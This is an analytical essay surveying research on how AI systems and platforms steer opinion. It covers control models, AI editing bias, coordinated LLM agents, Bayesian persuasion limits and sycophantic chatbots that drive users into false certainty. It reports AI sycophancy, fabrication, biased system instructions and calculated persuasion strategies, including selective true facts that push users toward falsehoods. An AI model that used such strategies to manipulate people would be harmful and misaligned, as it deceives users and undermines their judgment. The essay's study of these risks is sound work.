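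A single planner who can reach everybody can bring them all to one point. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a planner whose pushes never take anyone off the scale. In each round, the planner moves everyone part of the way to the target, and the network then mixes the results. Nobody has an anchor, because each round starts from wherever the last one ended. As worded, the theorem requires only that the planner's influence on each person stay above zero. That isn't quite enough, because the fading weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on also stay above zero, yet they left the woman halfway, at 65. The conclusion holds if the influence never falls below some fixed minimum above zero.

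The same paper works out what a limited budget buys. If a small effort e moves each of n people a share h·e of the way to the target, then a total effort of

(n/h) × ln(starting distance / permitted distance)

is enough, given sufficient time. With h at 0.1, bringing people from 70 points away to within 5 takes about 26 units per person. Halving the remaining distance always costs another 7, so near misses are cheap and precision is expensive. The planner need not know h beforehand, since the researchers' algorithm estimates it from people's reactions while it steers.

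### Steering by choosing who hears whom

A platform can also steer opinion without taking a position, by deciding whose posts reach whom. In *Steering opinion dynamics through control of social networks*, Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram (2024) study a controller that strengthens or weakens the links between people to bring them all to a target opinion. They prove that for any target strictly between the ends of the scale, some starting opinions and links make consensus at that target impossible.

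The proof constructs such a case. The target is 50. One person starts just below it, everyone else starts well above it, and the first person already listens to the others, who immediately start pulling that person upwards. The controller can cut the links, but only at a limited speed, and the person crosses 50 before the cut takes effect. Everyone is now above 50, and averaging can't bring anybody back down to 50.

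The theorem assumes that the controller acts only on links and that link strengths change at a bounded speed. It also assumes that influence between two people varies smoothly with the distance between their opinions and doesn't vanish when they agree, and that nobody has an anchor. In the bad starting conditions, the target lies inside the initial range of opinions and no gap between neighbouring opinions is too wide to bridge, so these conditions aren't obviously contrived. But the theorem only establishes that they exist, and they may be rare.

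Nugent and colleagues also prove that the controller can bring the group to any target strictly inside the initial range if it can weaken links fast enough, again provided that no gap is too wide. The speed their proof requires is very conservative. In an example with 50 people, the formula gave a required speed of about 1,200, but a speed of 1 worked. They then tried a simpler strategy in 10,000 random simulations. Every group reached consensus, and the strategy reliably hit targets in roughly the middle half of the scale. Their controller sees every opinion and can alter every link, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

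A platform can get around the impossibility theorem by adding its own opinions to the network. For example, a chatbot that always argues for 50 keeps 50 within the network's range of opinions. The theorem therefore limits a chatbot less than a feed that only rearranges other people's posts.

It also concerns agreement on an exact point, and campaigns usually aim for less. Hegselmann and colleagues define a "conviction interval" and count the voters whose opinions fall inside it. If the interval runs from 50 to 100, the first chatbot has won over both A and B, despite its rival.

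### AI that repeats or rewrites what people think

The chatbots discussed so far never change their position, but one that learns from its users' writing does. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) adds an "oracle" whose opinion is the community's average. Each of 500 simulated people averages the views within a confidence window around their own and may also give some weight to the oracle. Some of them have access to the true answer, set at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rodrigo ran each setting five times and offers no proofs.

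Without access to the truth, everyone converged on about 0.5, the average starting opinion, if they all listened to the oracle however far its view was from theirs, even with a weight of only 0.01. Rodrigo only simulates this result, but it has a short proof. The oracle tells everyone the same thing, so with a weight of 0.01 the distance between the two most extreme people shrinks by at least 1% every round. When people consulted the oracle only if its opinion fell within their window, separate camps usually survived.

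When everybody had access to the truth, the oracle could slow down its discovery, although Rodrigo had expected the opposite. If people give the oracle a weight of 0.32, 68% is left for everything else, including the evidence, so a pull toward the truth of 1% a round falls to 0.68%. The oracle helped when only a few people had access to the truth. Without the oracle, those who gave the truth a lot of weight moved so quickly that the others lost touch with them. With an oracle that everyone heard and weighted heavily enough, 5% of the population could bring the rest along. Restricting the oracle's sources to people with access to the truth made little difference to how close the community came to it.

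An AI can also sit between people and edit what they say to each other, as LinkedIn's tool for improving posts did until the company discontinued it in 2026. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* models this as a filter that moves every message a share w of the way toward a fixed position ν. The effect is that of an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone hears. The researchers prove that opinions settle at a unique resting point. If, in addition, everyone has the same anchor weight θ and the weights that others give each person also add up to 1, then

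shift in average opinion = (1 − θ) / [θ + (1 − θ)w] × one-off bias,

where the one-off bias is the average change that the AI would make by editing everybody's first opinion once.

If a population's average opinion is 30, θ is 0.2 and an AI moves each message a tenth of the way to 100, the one-off bias is 7 points and the multiplier is 2.86, so the average opinion rises by 20 points, to 50. The chatbot with a weight of 0.1 also moved the woman to 50 when she heard nobody else. Here, the shift happens without any user arguing for the AI's position. The multiplier can't exceed (1 − θ)/θ, which is 4 in this example, however weak the editing is.

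The proofs cover only this linear filter. To study more realistic filters, the researchers measured how Google's Gemma 3 12B altered real posts, then simulated the effect of such edits on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60% of the users edited their posts on abortion with the AI, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The network and the edits were real, but the users' reactions were simulated with the averaging rule.

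The study measured the editing bias itself. Nine language models rewrote posts on contested topics under instructions to preserve the meaning, and nearly all combinations of model and topic showed a lean, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The study also tested X's feature for having the chatbot Grok explain a post, using 78 posts about abortion. Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims were supportive and 4% were opposed. The researchers traced the imbalance to one line in X's instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. Whoever writes such a line can choose ν for every reader, though the study didn't measure whether any reader's opinion changed.

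### Steerers who respond to each other

The rival chatbots that A and B consulted held their positions regardless of what the other did, but in practice each sponsor would adjust to the other. In *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, Gentil and Bhaya (2026) model several steerers pushing the opinions of the same people. Each steerer tries to minimise the squared distance between those opinions and its own goal in the next round, plus a penalty for effort. They prove that each round has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of pushes from which no steerer gains by changing its push alone.

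A case with one person illustrates such an equilibrium. Suppose she keeps her current opinion unless steered. One steerer wants her at 100 and another wants her at 0, and each tries to minimize the sum of its squared effort and her squared distance from its target. She settles at 50, where one steerer adds 50 points in every round and the other takes 50 away. If both stopped, she would stay at 50, and each steerer's sum would halve.

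Gentil and Bhaya derive a formula for this waste and compute it for a network of three people and two steerers, where competition raises the steerers' total cost by 16.8%. That cost doesn't include any effects on the people being pushed. Gentil and Bhaya also prove that two steerers, by varying their goals, can move the opinions at rest in at most two independent directions. Two steerers therefore can't choose three people's resting opinions separately, however hard they push.

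Competition can also stop opinions from settling. In another example, three steerers have identical influence over three people. Opinions settle at any penalty for effort if the steerers take turns responding, but if all three respond at once to one another's last move, opinions settle only when the penalty exceeds 7.5. At a penalty of 6, the swings in opinion eventually grow by about a fifth each round. They can keep growing only because the model doesn't limit how hard a steerer can push. The model also assumes that steerers are short-sighted, and one that planned several rounds ahead might avoid these swings.

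### Eighty agents against a majority

All of these models represent a person as an equation. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* uses language models instead. In its main simulation, 200 simulated users, each based on the posting history of a real Reddit user, discuss a topic online for 50 rounds while 80 coordinated AI agents argue against the side that most of the users initially favour. The simulation has no human participants, so it doesn't directly measure how people's beliefs change.

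| Topic, and the side the agents took | On that side without the agents | On that side with them | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism, against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Brexit, in favour | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
| Abortion, against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism, against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

On capitalism, nearly all of the gain came from simulated users who would otherwise have been in favour. On feminism, the agents mainly moved a few supporters to no clear stance. The paper attributes this difference to a weaker consensus on capitalism. But without the agents, 89.4% of the simulated users ended in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism, which fits that explanation poorly.

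It is unknown how much of this would carry over to people. The profiles made the models behave more like the users they imitated. Models with a profile scored 0.68 out of 1 for adopting the right initial stance, compared with 0.39 without one. But a model that matches someone's past posts may not match how that person responds to pressure. Language models also tend to be sycophantic, so they may give way more easily than the people they imitate.

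In further runs on abortion, withdrawing the agents after 10 rounds left a shift of 1 point at the end, and withdrawing them after 30 left 5.5 points. Groups of 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect on the 200 users, but a group of 40 did, which the researchers interpret as a critical mass. Yet in a separate run, they put a single agent among 50 simulated users and varied how many of them saw its posts. The share against abortion rose from 10.4% when nobody saw the posts to 42.9% when everybody did. One agent among 50 users is well below the supposed critical mass, so the size of the audience may matter more than the number of agents. A popular chatbot is more like that single agent than like the campaign's 80 agents.

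## How far can messages move someone who reasons by Bayes' rule?

In the averaging models, a chatbot that argues for the cycle lane whatever the evidence still pulls its user along. It would have no effect on someone who reasons by the rules of probability and knows how the chatbot works. For her, a message counts as evidence only if the chatbot is more likely to send it when the claim is true than when it is false, or the other way round. Bayes' rule gives the exact change:

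new odds = old odds × (probability of the message if the claim is true) / (probability of the message if the claim is false).

A chatbot that sends the same message whether a claim is true or false leaves a Bayesian user's odds unchanged. To change them, its messages have to depend at least partly on the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, work out how much a sender can gain by choosing that dependence well.

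### The prosecutor and the judge

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 both verdicts are equally good for her, and by assumption she convicts.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but he must by law report the full outcome.

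If the prosecutor finds out nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. But he can get 60% convicted with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

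The prosecutor never deceives the judge. She knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, but she still can't do better than convict each defendant he flags. The prosecutor gains because he loses no convictions by clearing 40 defendants, whom she would have acquitted anyway. He can't get more convictions, because if he flagged a 31st innocent person, fewer than half of the flagged defendants would be guilty and she would acquit them all.

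### Beliefs have to average out

The judge ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, so her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, exactly where she started. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property Bayes plausibility: the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. They prove that nothing else restricts the sender. For any spread of posteriors with the right average, some way of choosing messages produces it. (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints*, study senders who must also obey outside limits on the posteriors they produce.)

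This gives a simple bound on reach. Let s be the share of conversations that end with a belief of at least q. Those conversations alone contribute at least s × q to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. The total has to equal the prior, so s × q can't exceed it:

chance of reaching a belief of at least q ≤ prior / q.

For the judge, this is 0.3/0.5 = 60%, so the prosecutor's plan is the best possible. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, he could get at most a third of the defendants convicted. At 99%, he could get at most 30.3% convicted, barely more than the 30% who are guilty.

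A sender can't shift the average belief of people who reason by Bayes' rule, only how widely their beliefs spread around it. A sponsor therefore can't use a chatbot to make such users more confident on average, but it can get more of them to sign a petition or buy a product if they start out too unsure to do so.

That average covers both true and false claims. The judge's average belief in guilt falls from 0.3 to 0.21 for innocent defendants and rises to 0.5 for guilty ones. Informative messages always move average belief toward the truth in this way, so no strategy can raise the average belief in a false claim among people who understand the strategy.

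### Talking until it works

A chatbot can keep talking until its user is convinced, and then stop. Statisticians have worried about a similar practice since the 1940s, in which researchers collect data until the result looks significant. With the usual significance tests, a researcher who keeps collecting data will always get a significant result eventually, even if there is no effect. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recall a well-known 2010 experiment on "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had checked the effect as the data came in.

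The trick doesn't work on someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly. This follows from an inequality about gamblers that Jean Ville published in 1939. A gambler who starts with one coin, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever holding 99 coins. The odds that a user gives a false claim behave like the gambler's coins. If she starts at even odds, or 1 to 1, the chatbot has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever making her 99% confident, which means odds of 99 to 1.

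1. Each message multiplies her odds by the ratio in Bayes' rule. When the claim is false, this multiplier averages 1 at most. To find the average, multiply each message's ratio by the probability of that message if the claim is false. That probability cancels the bottom of the ratio and leaves the probability of the message if the claim is true, and these add up to no more than 1. For an innocent defendant, a flag multiplies the judge's odds by 7/3 and has a probability of 3/7, while a clearance multiplies them by 0, so the average is exactly 1.
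2. Her odds are therefore never expected to rise with the next message, whatever the chatbot chooses to do and however cleverly it adapts to her replies.
3. Now imagine that she closes the app the moment her odds reach 99 and keeps that belief. Leaving a fair game early doesn't improve a gambler's average, so after any number of messages her odds still average at most 1.
4. Let c be the chance that she has reached 99 by then. Those conversations contribute at least 99 × c to the average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero. So 99 × c ≤ 1, and c is at most 1/99.

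The argument doesn't depend on the number of messages, so the bound holds for a conversation of any length. If she starts at 10%, her odds are 1/9, and the same steps give 99 × c ≤ 1/9, so her chance of reaching the target is at most 1/891. In general, the chance of ever reaching a target is at most the starting odds divided by the target odds.

| Her belief at the start | Chance of ever reaching 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
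|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 42.9% | 10.7% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | already there | 25.0% | 11.1% | 1.0% |

These upper limits apply to a false claim. For someone going from even odds to 99%, the prior/q bound is much higher, at 50.5%, because it also includes the half of cases in which the claim is true and she should be convinced.

This mathematics is not new. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that the average odds stay the same when the claim is false, and *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, proves Ville's inequality by the same method of stopping at the first crossing. D. Kerridge published the bound for Bayesian statisticians in 1963, and Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, fills in the missing steps and allows for unequal priors. To apply the bound to a chatbot, we only need to treat its messages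 as the data.

Fowlie's version also covers questions with several possible answers, which leave more room for error. Suppose one of ten people wrote an anonymous letter, and the user thinks each is equally likely to have written it. The odds against the true author start at 9 to 1, so the chance that a conversation ever pushes the user's probability for that person below 1% can be as high as 9/99, or 1 in 11.

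### How close a chatbot can get to the limit

Suppose the chatbot honestly reports studies of a claim one at a time and stops when the favourable ones are ahead. Each study favours the claim with probability 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false, so a favourable study doubles the user's odds and an unfavourable one halves them. If she starts at even odds, her confidence in the claim passes 99% once favourable studies outnumber unfavourable ones by seven, which brings her odds to 128 to 1. If the claim is false, the chance that this ever happens is (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128.

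That is less than 1 in 99 because her odds jump from 64 to 128 without stopping at 99. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives a formula for the whole shortfall, which includes both the effect of such jumps and the chance that she would never reach the target even if the claim were true. Ramdas and colleagues regard the inequality as quite tight in practice.

A chatbot can reach the limit exactly by endorsing every true claim and one in every 99 false claims. An endorsement then multiplies a user's odds that the claim is true by 99, and if the chatbot doesn't endorse the claim, she knows it is false. Suppose such a chatbot discussed a different false claim with each of a million users, who all started at even odds. Roughly 10,000 of them would become 99% confident in a false claim, and the chatbot would have to tell the other 990,000 the truth.

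The limit is much weaker when the target level of confidence is modest. The chatbot could bring up to a quarter of the people who start at even odds to 80% confidence in a falsehood, which may be enough confidence to change a vote.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proof assumes the user knows how likely the chatbot is to send each message if the claim is true and if it is false. Kamenica (2019) includes this in the definition of Bayesian persuasion, which concerns people "who understand how information is generated". Chatbot users are more likely to break this assumption than any other, because hardly anyone knows what a company trained its model to emphasise or what a sponsor wrote in the model's instructions. If the user's ratios are wrong, the multiplier in step 1 can average more than 1 when the claim is false, and the bound no longer holds.

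She might still learn from experience how far to trust it. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a receiver who doesn't know the sender's strategy and uses past results to choose how to act on each signal. Whether this protects her depends on how she learns. Suppose she can look back at all the times she gave a particular response to a signal and find that no other response would have worked noticeably better on those occasions. Then the sender's average gain can exceed the classic limit only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, even if the sender keeps changing its strategy and knows her method. If she meets only the weaker standard of doing about as well as the best single fixed rule for responding to signals, a sender that changes strategy over time can sometimes do significantly better than the classic limit.

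An earlier paper, *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023), found the same contrast. Small errors in how a receiver responds barely change what the sender can get, but receivers who learn are sometimes much easier to exploit. In both cases, learning requires feedback. A judge might eventually hear which convictions were wrong, but someone who asks a chatbot whether cycle lanes hurt shops will rarely find out whether the answer was right.

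In the classic model, the sender and the receiver also share a prior. The 1/99 bound doesn't need this, because it uses only the user's own starting odds. The user and whoever checks the bound need to agree only on how likely each message is if the claim is true and if it is false. *When several bayesians agree that there will be no reasoning to a foregone conclusion* (1996) extends a related result to an onlooker who accepts an investigator's statistical model but starts from a different prior. Chatbot users differ in their priors, and the bound gives less protection to people who already lean toward a falsehood. Someone who starts out 80% confident in one has odds of 4, so the limit on the chance of reaching 99% rises to 4 in 99.

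Persuasion is harder to plan when the sender and receiver have different priors. Alonso and Câmara analyse this case in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the share of guilty defendants, although the judge does. A small mistake can ruin his plan. If he flags three in seven innocent defendants because he thinks 30% are guilty, but the true share is 25%, a flag raises the judge's belief to only 44% and she acquits everybody. A cautious sender has to leave a margin for error and accept fewer convictions. A chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can narrow that margin by asking its user what she thinks.

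The remaining assumption is that the sender commits to a strategy in advance and the receiver knows what it is. Without commitment, the prosecutor would also want to flag the 40 innocent defendants his investigation had cleared. The judge would expect this, ignore the flags and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers have to register a drug trial before it starts. They also show that a sender can never gain more without commitment than with it. The limits therefore still hold for a chatbot that can't commit, provided the user understands its situation.

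Partial commitment can be enough to persuade. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank publishes its official report with some probability and otherwise publishes whatever the country's leader wants, and the firm that reads it can't tell which has happened. The prosecutor would be in the same position as the leader if he could replace the official result with a flag in a known share of cases. As long as the official result went out at least four times in seven, he could still get 60% convicted by ordering a more honest investigation to offset his tampering. If it went out less often, even a perfectly honest investigation couldn't offset the tampering, and he would get no convictions.

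A deployed language model only partly fits the commitment assumption. Its trained weights fix how it tends to respond, and the same weights serve millions of people. But the user can't work out its strategy from the weights, and the developer can replace them overnight. Of the three assumptions, the user's model of the sender matters most for her safety, because a wrong model removes the limit. Unequal priors change the numbers in the table, and weak commitment reduces the chatbot's power.

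### What the receiver gets out of it

The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she rightly acquits 40 and rightly convicts 30, so she is still right about 70. A fully honest investigation would have let her decide all 100 cases correctly.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how general this is. In their model, a user has n yes-or-no questions and wants to answer as many as possible correctly. An AI knows all the answers and wants to hear "yes" as often as possible. The user knows how the AI chooses its messages and responds rationally, so she never does worse on average than she would alone. If her expected score without the AI is R0, they prove that her score under a strategy that is best for the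 AI is at most

(n + R0) / 2,

which is halfway between her unaided score and full marks. Since she can get at least half the answers right by herself, the AI can't multiply her score by more than 3/2. The paper's title speaks of guarantees, but the theorem puts a ceiling on her benefit, not a floor under it.

The proof starts by giving the user a point for each correct answer and the AI a point for each "yes" she gives. Both can score when the true answer is yes, but only one can when it is no, so each further "yes" on a question whose true answer is no loses the user a point. The AI can secure a good number of points by showing her the true list of answers next to a second list drawn at random from the same prior, without revealing which is which. Wherever at least one list has a yes, the probability of yes is at least a half, so she is willing to answer "yes". Because the AI can always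 secure these points, the user can get at most half of her possible improvement.

She gains nothing if the questions are independent of one another, because the AI can play the prosecutor's trick on each one separately, and very little if they are nearly independent. Correlations make it harder for the AI to benefit without also informing her. In the paper's example with six correlated questions, her expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of about 1.26. The largest possible factor therefore lies between that and 1.5, but Yachbes and Tardos do not determine its exact value.

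Yachbes and Tardos model a single AI that sees everything. Competing AIs may help the user more than they did in the averaging models, where they only left her somewhere between their positions. Yachbes and Tardos cite a 2025 result by Collina and colleagues that competition between several misaligned AIs can leave a user about as well off as a perfectly aligned AI would, if her interests roughly match some weighted mixture of the AIs' goals.

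### Language models as strategic senders

To use any of this, a chatbot has to find a good strategy, and ordinary language offers no short list of messages to choose from. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) turns the problem into a search over prompts. Language models play both sides in dialogues about recommendation letters, court cases and law enforcement, and the search improves each side's prompt in response to the other's. The method reproduced classic results of the theory. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) has the persuader explain during the conversation how its messages depend on the facts. If the explanation is true, it gives the listener the model of the sender that the theory requires.

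*Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on 62 persuasion problems for which theory gives a clear answer. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the theory closely enough to pass. Both were trained to reason at length before they answer.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) measured how far language models could move another model's stance. They took 475 cases from four collections of human arguments and debates and had a sender model argue for a claim. The receiver, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, then rated its stance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

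| Sender | Average gain after one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You also trained an even smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, by rewarding it for moving the receiver, and its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The trained model also did better against two receivers not used in its training. In line with the theory, senders generally gained more when the receiver started with medium or high confidence in the claim than with low confidence.

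The size of the gains is harder to square with the theory, because under Bayes plausibility the average belief shouldn't move. Rounding explains part of the gains. If the receiver has an underlying view between 1 and 7 and reports the nearest whole number, a sender can exploit the rounding, much as the prosecutor exploits the judge's threshold. But the report is never more than half a point from the view, so rounding can add at most one point to the average, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27. The claims may have deserved more support than the receiver gave them at first, or the receiver may not have allowed for how the sender picked its arguments.

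Differences between receivers point toward the second explanation. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points but moved Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, by 1.48. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models don't reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, and telling them to do so may not be enough. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives its receiver that instruction, but its analysis doesn't rely on the receiver following it.

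Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review 149 of the conversations, all between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. Judging by their ratings, the receiver mostly changed its stance in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. The study didn't measure whether the arguments changed the reviewers' own minds.

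## What happens when the user misjudges how the chatbot picks its messages?

Someone who starts at even odds and knows how a chatbot chooses its messages has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% confident in a falsehood. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate users who know less about how the messages are chosen. They wanted to explain reports of people who came to hold outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed that the universe around him was false. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 such cases. Many commentators blame sycophancy, and the simulations test whether it could mislead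 even someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

### One round of the conversation

The user is unsure about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model, they are. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices a view, chosen at random in line with her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she speaks as if they were in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks at k new facts, such as a study of autism and a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each fact points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and toward the falsehood with probability 2/5.
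3. The chatbot picks one fact and reports it, truly or falsely. With probability π it is sycophantic and gives whichever report best supports the view she has just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial, which means that it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own idea of how the chatbot picks.

The chatbot doesn't know whether the claim is true and has no target. It only agrees with whatever she said last.

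Chandra and colleagues set k to 2, start the user at even odds and run each conversation for 100 rounds. They vary π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, simulate 10,000 conversations at each setting, and count how many ever bring the user to 99% confidence in the falsehood. They chose these values arbitrarily but found that the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them.

The analysis compares two kinds of chatbot and two kinds of user. When being sycophantic, a fabricating chatbot can misreport a fact, while a factual one can only choose which true fact to mention. A naive user assumes every chatbot is impartial. An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, and starts by treating every value of that frequency, π, as equally likely.

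| | Fabricating chatbot | Factual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | False certainty rises with π and reaches 50% at π = 1 | Less common, but still rises with π |
| Informed user | Much less common; above the impartial rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declines from 0.6 | Less common than for naive users, but rises with π and is above the impartial rate from 0.2 |

### Why the limit fails for a naive user

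A naive user thinks that each report is a true fact picked at random. A report that favours the falsehood therefore multiplies her odds on it by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, and a report that favours the truth multiplies them by 2/3. If she starts at even odds, she passes 99% once reports for the falsehood are twelve ahead, since eleven bring her odds to 86 to 1 and twelve to 130 to 1. If the chatbot is impartial, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)^12, or 0.77%, which is below the limit of 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues also found a very low rate at π = 0.

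At π = 1, the fabricating chatbot agrees with the user every time, whatever the facts. Half of the users then become certain of the falsehood and the other half of the truth. Neither half has learned anything about vaccines, because each report depends only on what the user has just said. The paper attributes the outcome to the user's first stated opinion. Under the model's rules, though, that opinion matches the final one only about 74% of the time, because the user can still voice the opposite view in the next few rounds.

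The researchers also tested a chatbot that makes up reports at random, regardless of the user's view, to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of unreliability. It also misled naive users, but significantly less often. At π = 1, its reports are equivalent to coin tosses, and the chance of a lead of twelve within 100 tosses is about 23%, less than half the sycophantic chatbot's rate.

The proof of the limit breaks at its first step, which requires that a message multiply the odds on a falsehood by no more than 1 on average. If q is the chance that a report favours the falsehood, the average is

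1.5q + (2/3)(1 − q).

The average multiplier is exactly 1 when q is 2/5, as the naive user assumes. But with a fully sycophantic fabricator, q is her current belief in the falsehood. The multiplier then averages 1.08 when her belief is at 50% and 1.42 when it is at 90%, so the bias toward the falsehood grows as she becomes more confident.

A factual chatbot is more constrained. With two facts to choose from, it can support the falsehood in 64% of the rounds in which the user voices it, and has to support it in 16% of the rounds in which she voices the truth, because both facts favor the falsehood. If she is equally likely to voice either, these average out to 40%, the same as for an honest chatbot. But once her belief in the falsehood passes about 71%, she hears more facts for it than against it and tends to drift further from the truth. These probabilities imply that if the chatbot were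 fully sycophantic and the conversation had no time limit, about 15% of naive users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, despite hearing only true statements.

### Users who suspect sycophancy

An informed user has to work out both whether the claim is true and how sycophantic the chatbot is (π). If the chatbot's reports keep matching what she has just said, she concludes that π is high and gives them less weight. In the simulations, informed users learned on average how sycophantic their chatbot was. When the chatbot was very sycophantic and fabricated information, they stayed near 50% confidence in the claim because they had no reliable source of information.

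Some users still became certain of the falsehood, and with a chatbot that fabricated, this happened most often at intermediate levels of sycophancy. Users can easily detect a chatbot that nearly always agrees, but one that agrees half the time and is honest the other half earns some trust, which makes users more likely to believe its fabrications. Even at π = 0.5, the user's average initial guess, the rate was higher than with an impartial chatbot.

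This is consistent with the limit of 1 in 99, because for the informed user the limit holds only on average over the sycophancy levels she thought possible. If her chatbot's π were drawn at random with every level equally likely, as she believes, her picture of the chatbot would be correct and her chance of false certainty would be at most 1/99. The rate can exceed 1/99 at some levels if it is lower at others. For example, it could average as much as 10 in 99 over one tenth of the range of π, but only if it were zero everywhere else.

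The reported results fit this. The fabricator raises the rate in the lower half of the range, but the rate declines in the upper half. Even a rate above the impartial one can be below 1 in 99, and the researchers describe some of the remaining increases as small. They add that small increases matter when a chatbot has so many users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

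The factual chatbot misled informed users more often than the fabricating one did, perhaps because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them. A fabricating chatbot can agree with the user every time, but a factual one sometimes has to report an unwelcome fact, which makes it look honest.

The paper's title is correct, but the risk differs greatly between its two kinds of "ideal Bayesian". The 50% rate applies to a user who reasons perfectly from a false assumption. Dropping that assumption removes most of the danger in the model, though warning real people may help much less.

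### A chatbot with a fixed target

The sycophantic chatbot in this model follows what the user says, so at least as many users end up certain of the truth as of the falsehood. A chatbot with a target belief would push users toward it whatever they said. The numbers below are calculations from the same model and parameters, not results from the paper.

Suppose a sponsor wants a naive user to believe the false claim that cycle lanes ruin nearby shops. A fabricator reports an invented fact supporting the claim in every round, which raises her belief in it from 50% to 99% in 12 messages. A user who starts at 10% needs 17 messages. Even a user who starts out 99% sure that the claim is false needs only 23, although the odds she gives the claim have to rise by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801.

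If the chatbot may report only true facts, it depends on what it finds. Each fact favours the truth with probability 0.6, so all k facts do so with probability 0.6^k, and the chatbot finds at least one that favours the falsehood in a share

1 − 0.6^k

of rounds. For k = 2 this is 64%. In the other 36%, it has to report a fact for the truth. The falsehood therefore gains 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 steps per round on average, where a step is one multiplication of the odds by 1.5. At that rate, a lead of twelve takes about 43 rounds.

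| Facts to choose from in each round | Rounds with a fact for the falsehood | Average number of rounds from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Rarely gets there (0.8% chance) |
| 2 | 64% | 43 |
| 3 | 78% | 21 |
| 5 | 92% | 14 |
| 10 | 99% | 12 |

If the chatbot has only one fact per round, it has nothing to select and is honest. With two, it would make about 97% of naive users certain of something false within 100 rounds, whereas the factual sycophant would mislead only about 15%, however many rounds it had. With ten, a ban on false statements barely hinders the chatbot. Real chatbots can usually find far more than ten facts about a disputed question, although those facts are rarely independent, as they are in the model.

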